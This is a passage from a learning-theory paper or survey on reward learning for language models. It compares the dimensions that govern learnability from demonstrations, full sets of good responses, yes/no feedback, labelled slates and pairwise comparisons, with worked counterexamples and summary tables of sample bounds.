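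Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every learner given n²/4 demonstrations, some problem in this class gives it an error above 1/(16n) with probability above 1/8. The following comparison uses δ = 1/8 and sets n to the largest whole number up to 1/(16ε).

| Error ε | Demonstrations needed | Full sets that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | more than 961 | 2,773 |
| 0.0001 | more than 97,656 | 27,726 |
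| 0.00001 | more than 9.7 million | 277,259 |

Cutting ε tenfold raises the lower bound for demonstrations about a hundredfold and the number of full sets tenfold. The lower bound exceeds the number of full sets only when ε is very small, but its constants are probably far from the best possible.

For larger ℓ, the grid has ℓ dimensions and ℓ responses, and the lower bound grows like 1/ε^ℓ. Using several independent grids multiplies the lower bound and the dimension d by the same factor, so the upper bound's linear dependence on d is also necessary in the worst case.

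### Why finite classes keep the faster rate

The weighted vote needs at most 2 ln(|R|/δ)/ε good demonstrations, whatever ℓ is. The grid lower bound is consistent with this because it uses a larger part of the grid as ε shrinks. An n × n grid has n² choices for the hidden lines and 2^(n²) patterns of defaults, so ln|R| is about 0.69n². With n proportional to 1/ε, ln|R| grows like 1/ε², and the weighted vote's bound grows like 1/ε³.

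At ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/8, for instance, the lower bound uses a grid with 62 rows and columns. This makes ln|R| about 2,670 and the weighted vote's bound about 5.3 million demonstrations, compared with the lower bound of 961. If the grid stays at this size while ε falls, ln|R| stays the same and the weighted vote's bound grows only like 1/ε. For the full class, ln|R| is unbounded because the class contains patterns on grids of every size.

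The demonstration theorem also covers every finite class. If the intersection class product-shatters n prompts, it realises at least 2^n patterns on them, but there are at most |R|^(ℓ+1) ways to choose the functions in an intersection from R. The dimension is therefore at most (ℓ + 1) log₂|R|, which is below 60 for a million functions and ℓ = 2. But for small ε, the weighted vote gives a better bound on the number of demonstrations.

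Some infinite classes also reach the 1/ε rate. Pour and colleagues defined an online dimension for demonstrations alone, L_unknown, and every class for which it is finite reaches this rate through the conversion from mistake bounds. The running-time cutoffs also reach it, even though their L_unknown is infinite. Adding one prompt for which both labels are good raises ℓ to 2 but doesn't change how many demonstrations are enough.

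Hanneke and colleagues use a similar example to show that the dimension of the intersection class does not determine the rate. In their class, d prompts each have exactly one good response, either 1 or 2, and one more prompt has all ℓ responses good. The intersection class has generalized Natarajan dimension d, yet (d ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrations are enough. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 993 demonstrations for any ℓ.

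## When the reward class is wrong or good responses are unlimited

The theorems for full sets and demonstrations assume that the true reward function lies in the reward class R and that no function in R accepts more than ℓ responses to a prompt. If the true reward can lie outside R, some very simple classes can no longer be learned from demonstrations alone. Without the bound ℓ, no dimension of the usual kind can separate the learnable classes from the rest.

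### A benchmark for a wrong reward class

In the agnostic setting of Hanneke and colleagues, each example is a prompt x and a set A of good responses, drawn from an arbitrary joint distribution. Two examples with the same prompt can have different sets, since two users may want different things. The learner's error is the probability that its response lies outside A. For each function in R, consider the probability that the set of responses it accepts differs from A. The benchmark is the lowest such probability over R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error must be at most ε above this benchmark.

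Anyone who knew the best function in R could match the benchmark by giving any response that the function accepts. But the benchmark counts a function as wrong on a prompt even if it misjudges only one response. Suppose there is only one prompt, response 1 is the only good response, and R contains a single function, which accepts responses 1 and 2. The benchmark is then 1, although a learner that answers 1 never fails. If every function in R misjudges at least one response to almost every prompt, the benchmark is close to 1 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

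More lenient benchmarks also have problems. For example, demonstrations can be useless under the online benchmark. Pour and colleagues also object to a measure in Joshi and colleagues' online analysis that scores the learner by the function that accepts the most demonstrations. That function may also accept many bad responses. In the extreme case, it accepts everything, so no response counts as an error.

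### Why full sets still work

With full sets, the same classes are learnable in the realizable and agnostic settings. The learner sees which responses were good, so it can test any predictor on the training data. For any h in R, the examples on which h has exactly the right set are realizable. The realizable method can therefore compress them into a short list of examples that determines a predictor with no mistakes on them. The learner doesn't know h, so it builds a predictor from every short list and keeps the one with the fewest training mistakes. That predictor makes at most as many training mistakes as h has wrong sets. The bound on the number of examples grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

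For some finite classes, Pour and colleagues obtain a better bound, of order log|R|/ε + log(1/δ)/ε², in which log|R| is divided by ε rather than ε².

Yes/no answers also allow such tests if there are only k possible responses. The learner submits responses chosen uniformly at random and counts k mistakes against a predictor each time the submitted response matches the predictor's own answer and gets a "no". Since a random response matches that answer only one time in k, the number of mistakes counted per submission equals the predictor's error on average.

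Demonstrations don't allow this, because when a predictor's answer differs from the demonstration, the learner cannot tell whether the answer was bad or another good response.

### Three situations with the same demonstrations

Hanneke and colleagues show that this can make learning impossible even with one prompt and three responses. The class contains three reward functions, which accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Pour and colleagues proved that online regret can grow linearly for this same class. The learner faces one of three situations, and the demonstrator picks at random among the good responses.

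| | Good in 2/3 of examples | Good in 1/3 of examples | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 2 and 3 | only 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 1 and 3 | only 2 | 2 |
| Situation 3 | 1 and 2 | only 3 | 3 |

In all three situations, the demonstrator shows responses 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each. The learner therefore cannot tell which situation it is in, no matter how many demonstrations it sees.

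As in the online version, the worst answer is bad in two thirds of examples, either of the others is bad in one third, and the benchmark is 1/3. Whatever the learner does, it gives some response with probability at least 1/3. In the situation where that response is the worst answer, its expected error is at least

(1/3)(2/3) + (2/3)(1/3) = 4/9,

which exceeds the benchmark by 1/9. Answering at random achieves exactly 4/9 in all three situations, so no learner can do better in the worst of them.

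A single full set would settle the matter if these were the only possibilities, because the six sets in the table are all different.

The dimensions of the intersection class determine learnability from demonstrations in the realizable setting, but they do not reflect this difficulty. They all equal 1 both for this class and for the class whose three functions accept only response 1, only response 2 and only response 3, respectively. Yet the second class is agnostically learnable by a learner that outputs the most common demonstration. Every response is good at least as often as the demonstrator shows it, and the demonstrator shows it at least as often as it is the only good response. With enough examples to estimate the frequencies, the most common demonstration therefore does about as well as the best function in the class.

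### Local compatibility

A class is *locally compatible* if, whenever one function accepts only response a to a prompt, every function that accepts two or more responses to that prompt also accepts a. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class must be locally compatible to be agnostically learnable from demonstrations. A class fails this condition if, for the same prompt, one function accepts only response 1 and another accepts only responses 2 and 3.

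| Share of examples | Demonstration | Good responses in situation P | Good responses in situation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 and 3 | only 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 and 3 | only 3 |

The benchmark error is at most 40% in P and at most 60% in Q. Answering 1 gives an error of 60% in both, which is at least 20 percentage points above the benchmark in P. Answering 2 or 3 gives an error of 40% in P and 70% in Q, which is at least 10 points above the benchmark in Q. Because the learner cannot tell P from Q, its expected error exceeds the benchmark by at least 1/15 in one of them, however it mixes its answers.

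Local compatibility is not enough. The class with {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} satisfies it trivially, because none of its functions accepts exactly one response. But the class has no safe answer, meaning a response that belongs to all the larger sets. Hanneke and colleagues therefore also assume that the class is *nondegenerate*, meaning that it contains two functions that each accept exactly one response to every prompt and never the same one. An example is any class that includes "only 1 is ever good" and "only 2 is ever good". If such a class is locally compatible, responses 1 and 2 both belong to every larger set, so either is a safe answer whenever the true set is one of the larger sets.

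### The collapsed class

A safe answer works for all the larger sets, so the learner does not need information about what else they contain. The *collapsed class* omits this information by replacing every set of two or more accepted responses with the same new symbol, ◇. Where a function accepts only one response, the collapsed class keeps that response. Each collapsed function gives one label per prompt, so the ordinary DS dimension for multiclass learning applies.

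**Theorem** (Hanneke and colleagues). If the response space is countable, a nondegenerate reward class is agnostically learnable from demonstrations if and only if it is locally compatible and its collapsed class has finite DS dimension.

When every prompt has some function in R that accepts at least two responses, a condition on the VC dimension can replace the one on the DS dimension. Each function in R labels a pair (x, y) yes or no according to whether y is the only good response to x. These labelings must have finite VC dimension, counted only where the functions are defined.

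The learner in the proof divides the prompts into two groups. On prompts where no function accepts more than one response, it treats the demonstration as the correct label and runs an agnostic multiclass learner. On the remaining prompts, it gives only responses that some function accepts as the only good response. If the best function in R accepts several responses there and its set is correct, the learner's answer is also good. If its set is wrong, the benchmark already includes a mistake. The learner therefore only has to match the best function where that function accepts a single response, and demonstrations are enough for this comparison.

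A small example shows why the dimension of the collapsed class matters. It has infinitely many prompts and two responses, 1 and 2. The class contains every function that accepts either only 1 or both responses on each prompt, which we call ordinary, and one more function that accepts only 2 on every prompt. This class is nondegenerate and locally compatible, and in the realizable setting it is easy to learn from demonstrations. If any demonstration shows 1, the true function is ordinary, so the learner can always answer 1. Otherwise the learner always answers 2, and ln(1/δ)/ε demonstrations are enough to keep the probability of an error above ε to at most δ.

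But the collapsed class contains every pattern of 1 and ◇, so its DS dimension is infinite. An agnostic learner can fail when the demonstrator shows response 1 on a random quarter of the prompts and response 2 on the rest. In one situation, both responses are good wherever the demonstrator shows 2, and an ordinary function is exactly right, so the benchmark is 0. In the other, only the demonstrated response is good, and the function that accepts only 2 gives a benchmark of at most about 1/4.

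On a new prompt, answering 2 gives an error of 1/4 in the first situation, where the benchmark is 0. Answering 1 gives an error of 3/4 in the second, where the benchmark is at most about 1/4. If the prompts far outnumber the demonstrations, the error of a learner that mixes the two answers still exceeds the benchmark by about 1/6 in one of the situations.

Hanneke and colleagues leave open which degenerate classes are agnostically learnable from demonstrations. Local compatibility is already a demanding condition for text. If one function in R accepts only one program for a prompt, every function in R that accepts several programs for that prompt must also accept that one.

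### Dimensions with finite witnesses

Now suppose that the true reward lies in R again, and that each prompt has finitely many good responses, but no single bound ℓ on their number holds for every prompt.

A dimension has *finite witnesses* if its value for a class is the supremum of its values on finite subclasses. The VC dimension has this property because 2^d functions are enough to shatter d inputs. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Supervised Online Learnability* (2023) describes a closely related requirement, the *finite character property*, under which finitely many inputs and functions must be enough to show that the dimension is at least d. Without some such requirement, one could define a "dimension" that is 0 for learnable classes and infinite for all others, which would not explain why a class is learnable.

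Some learning problems have no dimension of this kind. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017) gives a problem whose learnability depends on the size of the continuum, which the standard axioms of mathematics leave undecided. *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023) and *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) prove related results for learning probability distributions and for bandit problems, but the obstacle for reward classes does not depend on the axioms.

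### A construction in blocks

Hanneke and colleagues divide the prompts into infinitely many blocks. Block j has infinitely many prompts, each with j + 2 possible responses. Each function in the class R_j rejects exactly one response to each prompt in block j and accepts every response to prompts in other blocks. The rejected response is 1, except on finitely many prompts, where it can be any of the j + 2.

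No R_j is learnable. Suppose the test prompts come from a very large part of block j, and the rejected response for each is chosen at random. On a prompt outside the training data, any answer the learner gives is bad with probability at least 1/(j + 2). Random guessing achieves this error, and no amount of data improves on it. This error is 1/3 for block 1 and 1% for block 98. Seeing full sets doesn't help, because the set for one prompt gives no information about the other prompts.

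The union of one finite subclass from each R_j is learnable. Each finite subclass has only finitely many exceptional prompts, where some function rejects a response other than 1. To reach an expected error of 5%, the learner guesses at random on prompts in block 38 and later. Each of these prompts has at least 40 responses, so guessing fails at most 2.5% of the time. In the first 37 blocks, the learner repeats the demonstration if it has seen one for the prompt, and otherwise answers 2. It can fail there only on exceptional prompts that are missing from the training data. If these blocks contain 1,000 exceptional prompts, 39,999 demonstrations keep the expected error from missing prompts below 2.5%.

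No dimension with finite witnesses is finite exactly on the learnable classes, whether the data are full sets or demonstrations. Such a dimension would be infinite for every R_j, so each R_j would have a finite subclass of dimension at least j. The union of these subclasses would then have infinite dimension, although it is learnable.

A second version of the argument shows that no single whole-number dimension can bound the number of examples needed, even if the dimension lacks finite witnesses. Suppose a formula gives a sufficient number of examples for every learnable class in terms of ε, δ and a single whole number assigned to the class. In each block j, one can choose a finite subclass so large that reaching an error well below 1/(j + 2) takes more examples than the formula gives for any value up to j. The union of these subclasses is learnable, so it has some finite value d, but every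 block from d onwards requires more examples than the formula gives for d.

### A separate dimension for each accuracy

The fat-shattering dimension avoids a similar problem for real-valued functions by taking a separate value at each margin. One could likewise look for a family of dimensions, one for each accuracy ε, that are all finite exactly when the class is learnable. The block construction doesn't rule this out, because for any fixed ε, random guessing reaches accuracy ε on all but finitely many blocks.

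Hanneke and colleagues rule out such families for learning from demonstrations when a prompt can have infinitely many good responses. Their result requires every dimension in the family to have finite witnesses and to stay the same when the responses are renamed. Their example has responses 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. On each prompt, exactly one of 0 and 1 is good. Every other response is either good on every prompt or bad on every prompt, and under each reward function, only finitely many of them are bad.

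This class is not learnable from demonstrations. The demonstrator can show only 0s and 1s, which give no information about new prompts. For any learner, some reward function forbids nearly all the stock replies that the learner is likely to use, so the worst-case error is 1/2 at every sample size. But the subclass in which reply 2 is never forbidden can be learned without data. Any finite group of functions from the full class has some stock reply that they all allow, and swapping the labels of that reply and reply 2 moves the group into this subclass. A dimension with the two required properties therefore has the same value for both classes.

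With full sets, one example is enough to learn the class, because any stock reply in the set is good for every prompt. Hanneke and colleagues leave open, for both full sets and demonstrations, whether a suitable family of dimensions exists when every prompt has finitely many good responses.

### Open-ended text

A developer can always restore the bound ℓ by limiting response length. This makes the response space finite, although a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The generalized Natarajan dimension then again determines which classes are learnable from full sets, but the bounds on the number of examples become too large to be useful. If a prompt can have a million good programs and ε is 0.1, the factor 1/ε^ℓ in the general bound for demonstrations is 10^1,000,000.

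A prompt can have many good responses without being hard to answer. In the block construction, random guessing improves as the number of good responses grows. The impossibility theorem applies only to a single test for all reward classes, so it doesn't rule out guarantees for some of them. For example, the weighted vote learns any finite reward class from a number of good demonstrations that doesn't depend on how many responses are good.

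The alignment dimension of Hanneke, Wang and Xu has finite witnesses. It characterises learnability with no bound on the number of good responses, because their learner only selects from a slate of responses sampled from the reference policy. If that policy produces a good response with probability at least γ, a large enough slate is likely to contain one, however many good responses exist.

The block argument fails for selection because a selector can choose only among responses that the reference policy generates. Suppose the reference policy generates only responses 1 and 2 in block j, equally often, and exactly one of them is good on each prompt. On a new prompt, the selector usually receives both and picks the bad one about half the time, however many other good responses exist. Its error therefore stays near 1/2 in every block instead of falling like 1/(j + 2). If the finite subclass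 for each block j includes, for some j prompts, every way of making exactly one of responses 1 and 2 bad on each prompt, the union of the subclasses has infinite alignment dimension. No selector can learn this union, although a learner that generates its own responses can.

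## How the dimensions compare on the same reward classes

A learner that writes its own responses can learn the union of block subclasses, but a selector cannot. Computing several dimensions for the same reward class shows where such differences come from.

Suppose every reward function in R is binary and accepts at least one and at most ℓ responses to each prompt. The definitions alone then imply that

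generalized Natarajan dimension ≤ alignment dimension ≤ VC dimension ≤ log₂|R|,

where the VC dimension treats R as a class of binary functions of pairs (x, y).

### Proof of the chain

For the first inequality, suppose R product-shatters n prompts, so that each prompt has a finite conflicting family of sets. We can drop sets from each family until removing any one more would leave the rest with a common response. At least two sets remain in each family, because a single non-empty set doesn't conflict.

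For any two remaining sets A and B, neither contains the other, because if A lay inside B, dropping B would not change the intersection and the family would still conflict. So some response a belongs to A but not B, and some response b belongs to B but not A. For example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} give a = 2 and b = 3.

Each prompt x forms a triple (x, a, b) with its responses a and b. For every way of choosing A or B at each prompt, some function in R accepts exactly the chosen sets. That function accepts a and rejects b where the choice is A, and does the reverse where the choice is B, so R alignment-shatters the n triples. This step doesn't use the bound ℓ, which Hanneke and colleagues need for their learning theorems.

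For the second inequality, suppose R alignment-shatters d triples. Keeping only the prompt and first response from each triple gives d pairs (x, y). These pairs are all different, because Hanneke, Wang and Xu show that shattered triples with the same prompt have no response in common. R realises every pattern of good and bad on the pairs, so its VC dimension is at least d. The third inequality holds because shattering d pairs takes at least 2^d functions.

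If there are finitely many possible responses, the chain implies that any class a selector can learn from labelled slates has a finite generalized Natarajan dimension and is therefore also learnable from full sets and from yes/no answers.

### How large the gaps can be

The table gives the dimensions of five classes on n prompts. The last column gives the generalized Natarajan dimension of the intersection class, which determines learnability from demonstrations when there are finitely many responses. The entries follow from the definitions.

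| Good responses to each prompt | Generalized Natarajan | Alignment | VC | log₂\|R\| | Intersection class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, and sometimes 2 | 0 | 0 | n | n | 0 |
| 1, and either 2 or 3 | 0 | n | n | n | 0 |
| 1 or 2 or both, where one of them is good on every prompt | 1 | 1 | n | just under n + 1 | n |
| Any two of 1, 2 and 3 | n | n | n | 1.58n | n |
| One of two labels, determined by a cutoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | log₂(n + 1) | 1 |

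With infinitely many prompts, every entry that grows with n becomes infinite. The first class, which has an always-good response, has alignment dimension 0 but infinite VC dimension. The second has generalized Natarajan dimension 0 but infinite alignment dimension. The class of cutoffs is infinite but still has VC dimension 1. The gap in each inequality in the chain can therefore be infinite.

The VC dimension can exceed the alignment dimension even when every prompt has exactly one good response. In a class from Daniely and colleagues, each function returns the name of a set A on prompts in A and a star on all others. If A can be any finite set, the star can be right or wrong in any pattern across finitely many prompts, so the VC dimension is infinite. But the name of A identifies the whole function, so the good responses to two prompts can't vary independently between two fixed options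 each, and the alignment dimension is 1.

### Two libraries

The third class in the table separates labelled slates from demonstrations. Suppose responses 1 and 2 use different libraries for a programming task. One library works on every prompt, and the other works on some prompts and fails on others in an arbitrary pattern. The learner doesn't know which library is reliable.

A single slate with one good and one bad response is enough to identify the reliable library, because the library that failed cannot be the reliable one. For the same reason, no function in the class makes only response 1 good on one prompt and only response 2 good on another, so the alignment dimension is 1.

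Demonstrations contain no failures. Suppose a fair coin selects a library for each prompt, and the demonstrator always uses the selected one. Two explanations fit these data equally well:

- Library 1 is reliable, and library 2 works only where the coin selected it.
- Library 2 is reliable, and library 1 works only where the coin selected it.

If each library is equally likely to be the reliable one, either response to a new prompt is bad with probability 1/4. For example, response 1 is bad if library 2 is the reliable one and the coin selected it. With far more prompts than demonstrations, no learner can get its average error much below 25%.

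This difficulty appears in the intersection class. Where the coin selected library 1, both explanations accept response 1 but only one accepts response 2, so their intersection accepts only response 1. Likewise, the intersection accepts only response 2 where the coin selected library 2. Every pattern of coin flips is possible, so the class has dimension n.

A finite alignment dimension is therefore not enough for learning from demonstrations. It isn't necessary either, because a learner can succeed on the second class in the table without any data by always giving response 1.

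### Selection and free prediction

The second class is easy to learn with free prediction, where the learner can give any response. However, no selector can learn it, because the guarantee must also hold for reference policies that generate only responses 2 and 3. Adding response 1 to every slate would remove this problem without requiring any labels.

Selection can also be the easier task when there are infinitely many possible responses. If each prompt has exactly one good response, two shattered triples cannot share a prompt, because some choice would make two responses to that prompt good. The alignment dimension therefore equals the Natarajan dimension in this case.

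For example, Brukhim and colleagues describe a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. A selector can learn this class from labelled slates, but a learner that has to produce its own response cannot learn it even from full sets. The selector can learn it because the reference policy reduces infinitely many possible responses to k candidates, at least one of which is probably good.

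Hanneke, Wang and Xu also describe a mixed problem in which the learner trains on labelled slates but then produces its own response, as RLHF methods do. They leave open which classes are learnable in this setting. A finite alignment dimension is enough if the learner can sample from the reference policy at test time, because it can draw a slate and select from it. A finite dimension isn't necessary, since the second class in the table can be learned without data here too.

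### Reward differences at two margins

The alignment dimension is also a fat-shattering dimension. For binary rewards, the difference Δr = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) is −1, 0 or 1. The definition that Khalife and Lodi use allows a separate witness level s for each triple. At margin 1, a difference marked high must be at least s + 1 and one marked low must be at most s − 1. Since no difference exceeds 1, s is at most 0. Since none is below −1, s is at least 0. The witness level must therefore be exactly 0, with high meaning that only y is good and low meaning that only y′ is good. This is the definition of alignment-shattering, so

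alignment dimension of R = fat-shattering dimension of the reward differences at margin 1.

The same equality holds at every margin above 1/2 and up to 1, because the high and low values must then differ by more than 1 and so can only be 1 and −1. At margins above 1, they would have to differ by more than 2, which is impossible, so the fat-shattering dimension is 0.

At margin 1/2 the dimension can be much larger. A witness level of 1/2 separates a reward difference of 1 from a difference of 0, so the dimension also depends on whether two responses are tied. In the class where response 1 is always good, the difference between responses 1 and 2 is 1 on prompts where response 2 is bad and 0 on prompts where it is good. These values vary freely across prompts, so the dimension at margin 1/2 is infinite even though the alignment dimension is 0.

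Estimating reward differences is therefore harder than choosing a response. Suppose a fair coin decides whether response 2 is good on each prompt. On a new prompt, the best estimate of the difference is 1/2, and its squared error is 1/4 however many examples the learner has seen on other prompts. Response 1 is a correct choice either way, but under the Bradley–Terry model the learner cannot tell whether annotators would prefer it 73% or 50% of the time on that prompt.

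A finite VC dimension d rules out this kind of gap. The differences on t triples depend on at most 2t rewards, and R realises at most (2et/d)^d patterns of those rewards. Fat-shattering the triples requires 2^t patterns, which exceeds this bound when t > 5d, so the fat-shattering dimension of the differences is at most 5d at every margin.

The treatment of ties also matters for comparators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward functions so that the share of them preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Its comparators return 1 when r(x, y₁) ≥ r(x, y₂), so a tie counts as 1. The paper's guarantee requires these comparators to have finite VC dimension. For linear rewards, that dimension is at most the number of features. In the always-good class, the comparator of response 2 with response 1 returns 1 exactly where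 response 2 is good, so the VC dimension is infinite. For binary rewards, requiring finite VC dimension is therefore stricter than requiring only one good response.

### Where the online dimensions fit

The dimensions for prompts that arrive in sequence form a second chain:

generalized Natarajan dimension ≤ L_set ≤ L_known ≤ L_unknown ≤ log₂|R|.

Pour and colleagues proved the last three inequalities for finite classes. The first follows from the definitions. The adversary presents the product-shattered prompts one at a time. After each answer, it reveals a set from that prompt's conflicting family that excludes the answer. Such a set always exists, and some function in R accepts exactly the revealed sets, so the learner makes a mistake on every prompt.

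A similar argument covers demonstrations. Suppose the intersection class product-shatters n prompts. The adversary again picks a set that doesn't contain the learner's answer, but demonstrates only one response from it. The chosen sets come from an intersection of at most ℓ + 1 functions in R. All of these functions accept every demonstration, and at least one of them rejects each answer. One function must therefore reject at least n/(ℓ + 1) of the n answers, so

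generalized Natarajan dimension of the intersection class ≤ (ℓ + 1) L_unknown.

For the two libraries, intersections of two functions produce every pattern, so L_unknown is at least n/2. An adversary can force mistakes on half of the prompts, even though the alignment dimension is 1.

The alignment dimension can be larger or smaller than the online dimensions in the second chain. The class whose functions accept response 1 and either 2 or 3 has infinite alignment dimension, but all three online dimensions are 0 because every function accepts response 1. Real-valued cutoffs have alignment dimension 1 and infinite online dimensions.

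### The cases side by side

For noisy comparisons with real-valued rewards, no known dimension plays the same role. The accuracy bound of Pukdee and colleagues depends on the connectivity λ and a margin threshold τ. For linear rewards with a fixed range, and for fixed δ, it implies that on the order of 1/(λ²τ⁴ε²) comparisons are enough to rank all but a share ε of test pairs correctly, not counting pairs whose true margin is below τ. Halving τ therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by 16.

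These factors describe the bound and may overstate how many comparisons are actually needed. At equal τ and ε, the formula requires about 13 times as many comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF as from HH-RLHF because PKU-SafeRLHF has lower connectivity. Yet results on PKU-SafeRLHF were slightly better with the same number of comparisons.

The table below omits constants and logarithmic factors, treats ℓ as fixed, and assumes dimensions of at least 1. N is the number of possible responses. Outside the agnostic row, the true reward lies in R, and all labels and demonstrations are correct apart from the noise in noisy comparisons. The rows for full sets, yes/no answers and demonstrations assume at most ℓ good responses per prompt, except the finite-R row and the last row.

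| Data | Task | Deciding quantity | Sufficient number of examples | Finite value is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons | Predict new comparisons | VC dimension d of the comparators | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Necessary and sufficient |
| Noisy comparisons, linear rewards | Order test pairs with margin at least τ | Connectivity λ and margin τ, both above zero | 1/(λ²τ⁴ε²) for fixed δ | Not a dimension; the condition is sufficient |
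| Labelled slates of size k | Select a good candidate | Alignment dimension d | k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε | Necessary and sufficient |
| Full sets, N responses | Give a good response | Generalized Natarajan dimension d | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Necessary and sufficient |
| Yes/no answers, N responses | Give a good response | Generalized Natarajan dimension d | Nd log(1/δ)/ε | Necessary and sufficient |
| Full sets, countably many responses | Give a good response | Packed dimension p | (p + log(1/δ))/ε | Necessary and sufficient |
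| Demonstrations, finite R | Give a good response | log\|R\| | (log\|R\| + log(1/δ))/ε | Sufficient |
| Demonstrations, N responses | Give a good response | Generalized Natarajan dimension d of the intersection class | d log(1/δ)/ε^ℓ | Necessary and sufficient |
| Demonstrations, countably many responses | Give a good response | Packed dimension p of the intersection class | p log(1/δ)/ε^ℓ | Necessary and sufficient |
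| Demonstrations, agnostic, nondegenerate R | Come within ε of the benchmark | DS dimension of the collapsed class | No general bound | Necessary and sufficient, together with local compatibility |
| Feedback after each prompt in a sequence, N responses | Limit the number of mistakes | L_set, L_known or L_unknown, depending on the feedback | Mistakes at most equal to the dimension | Necessary and sufficient for a deterministic learner |
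| Full sets or demonstrations, finitely many good responses but no common bound ℓ | Give a good response | No dimension with finite witnesses | No bound from one whole-number dimension | Not applicable |

Two of the conditions, finite log|R| and nonzero connectivity, are sufficient for learning but not necessary. Cutoffs are learnable from demonstrations even though log|R| is infinite, because each input has one correct label and each demonstration shows that label. Connectivity can be zero when two rewards agree on the training differences but disagree on the size of the test differences, yet the learned reward may still order every test pair correctly.

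The conditions that are both necessary and sufficient determine whether a class is learnable, but the number of extra examples needed for higher accuracy varies between the rows. Cutting ε tenfold multiplies the bound by about ten for full sets and by a hundred for noisy comparisons. For demonstrations with ℓ = 3, it multiplies the general bound by a thousand, and some reward classes, such as the grid classes, do require growth of this order.
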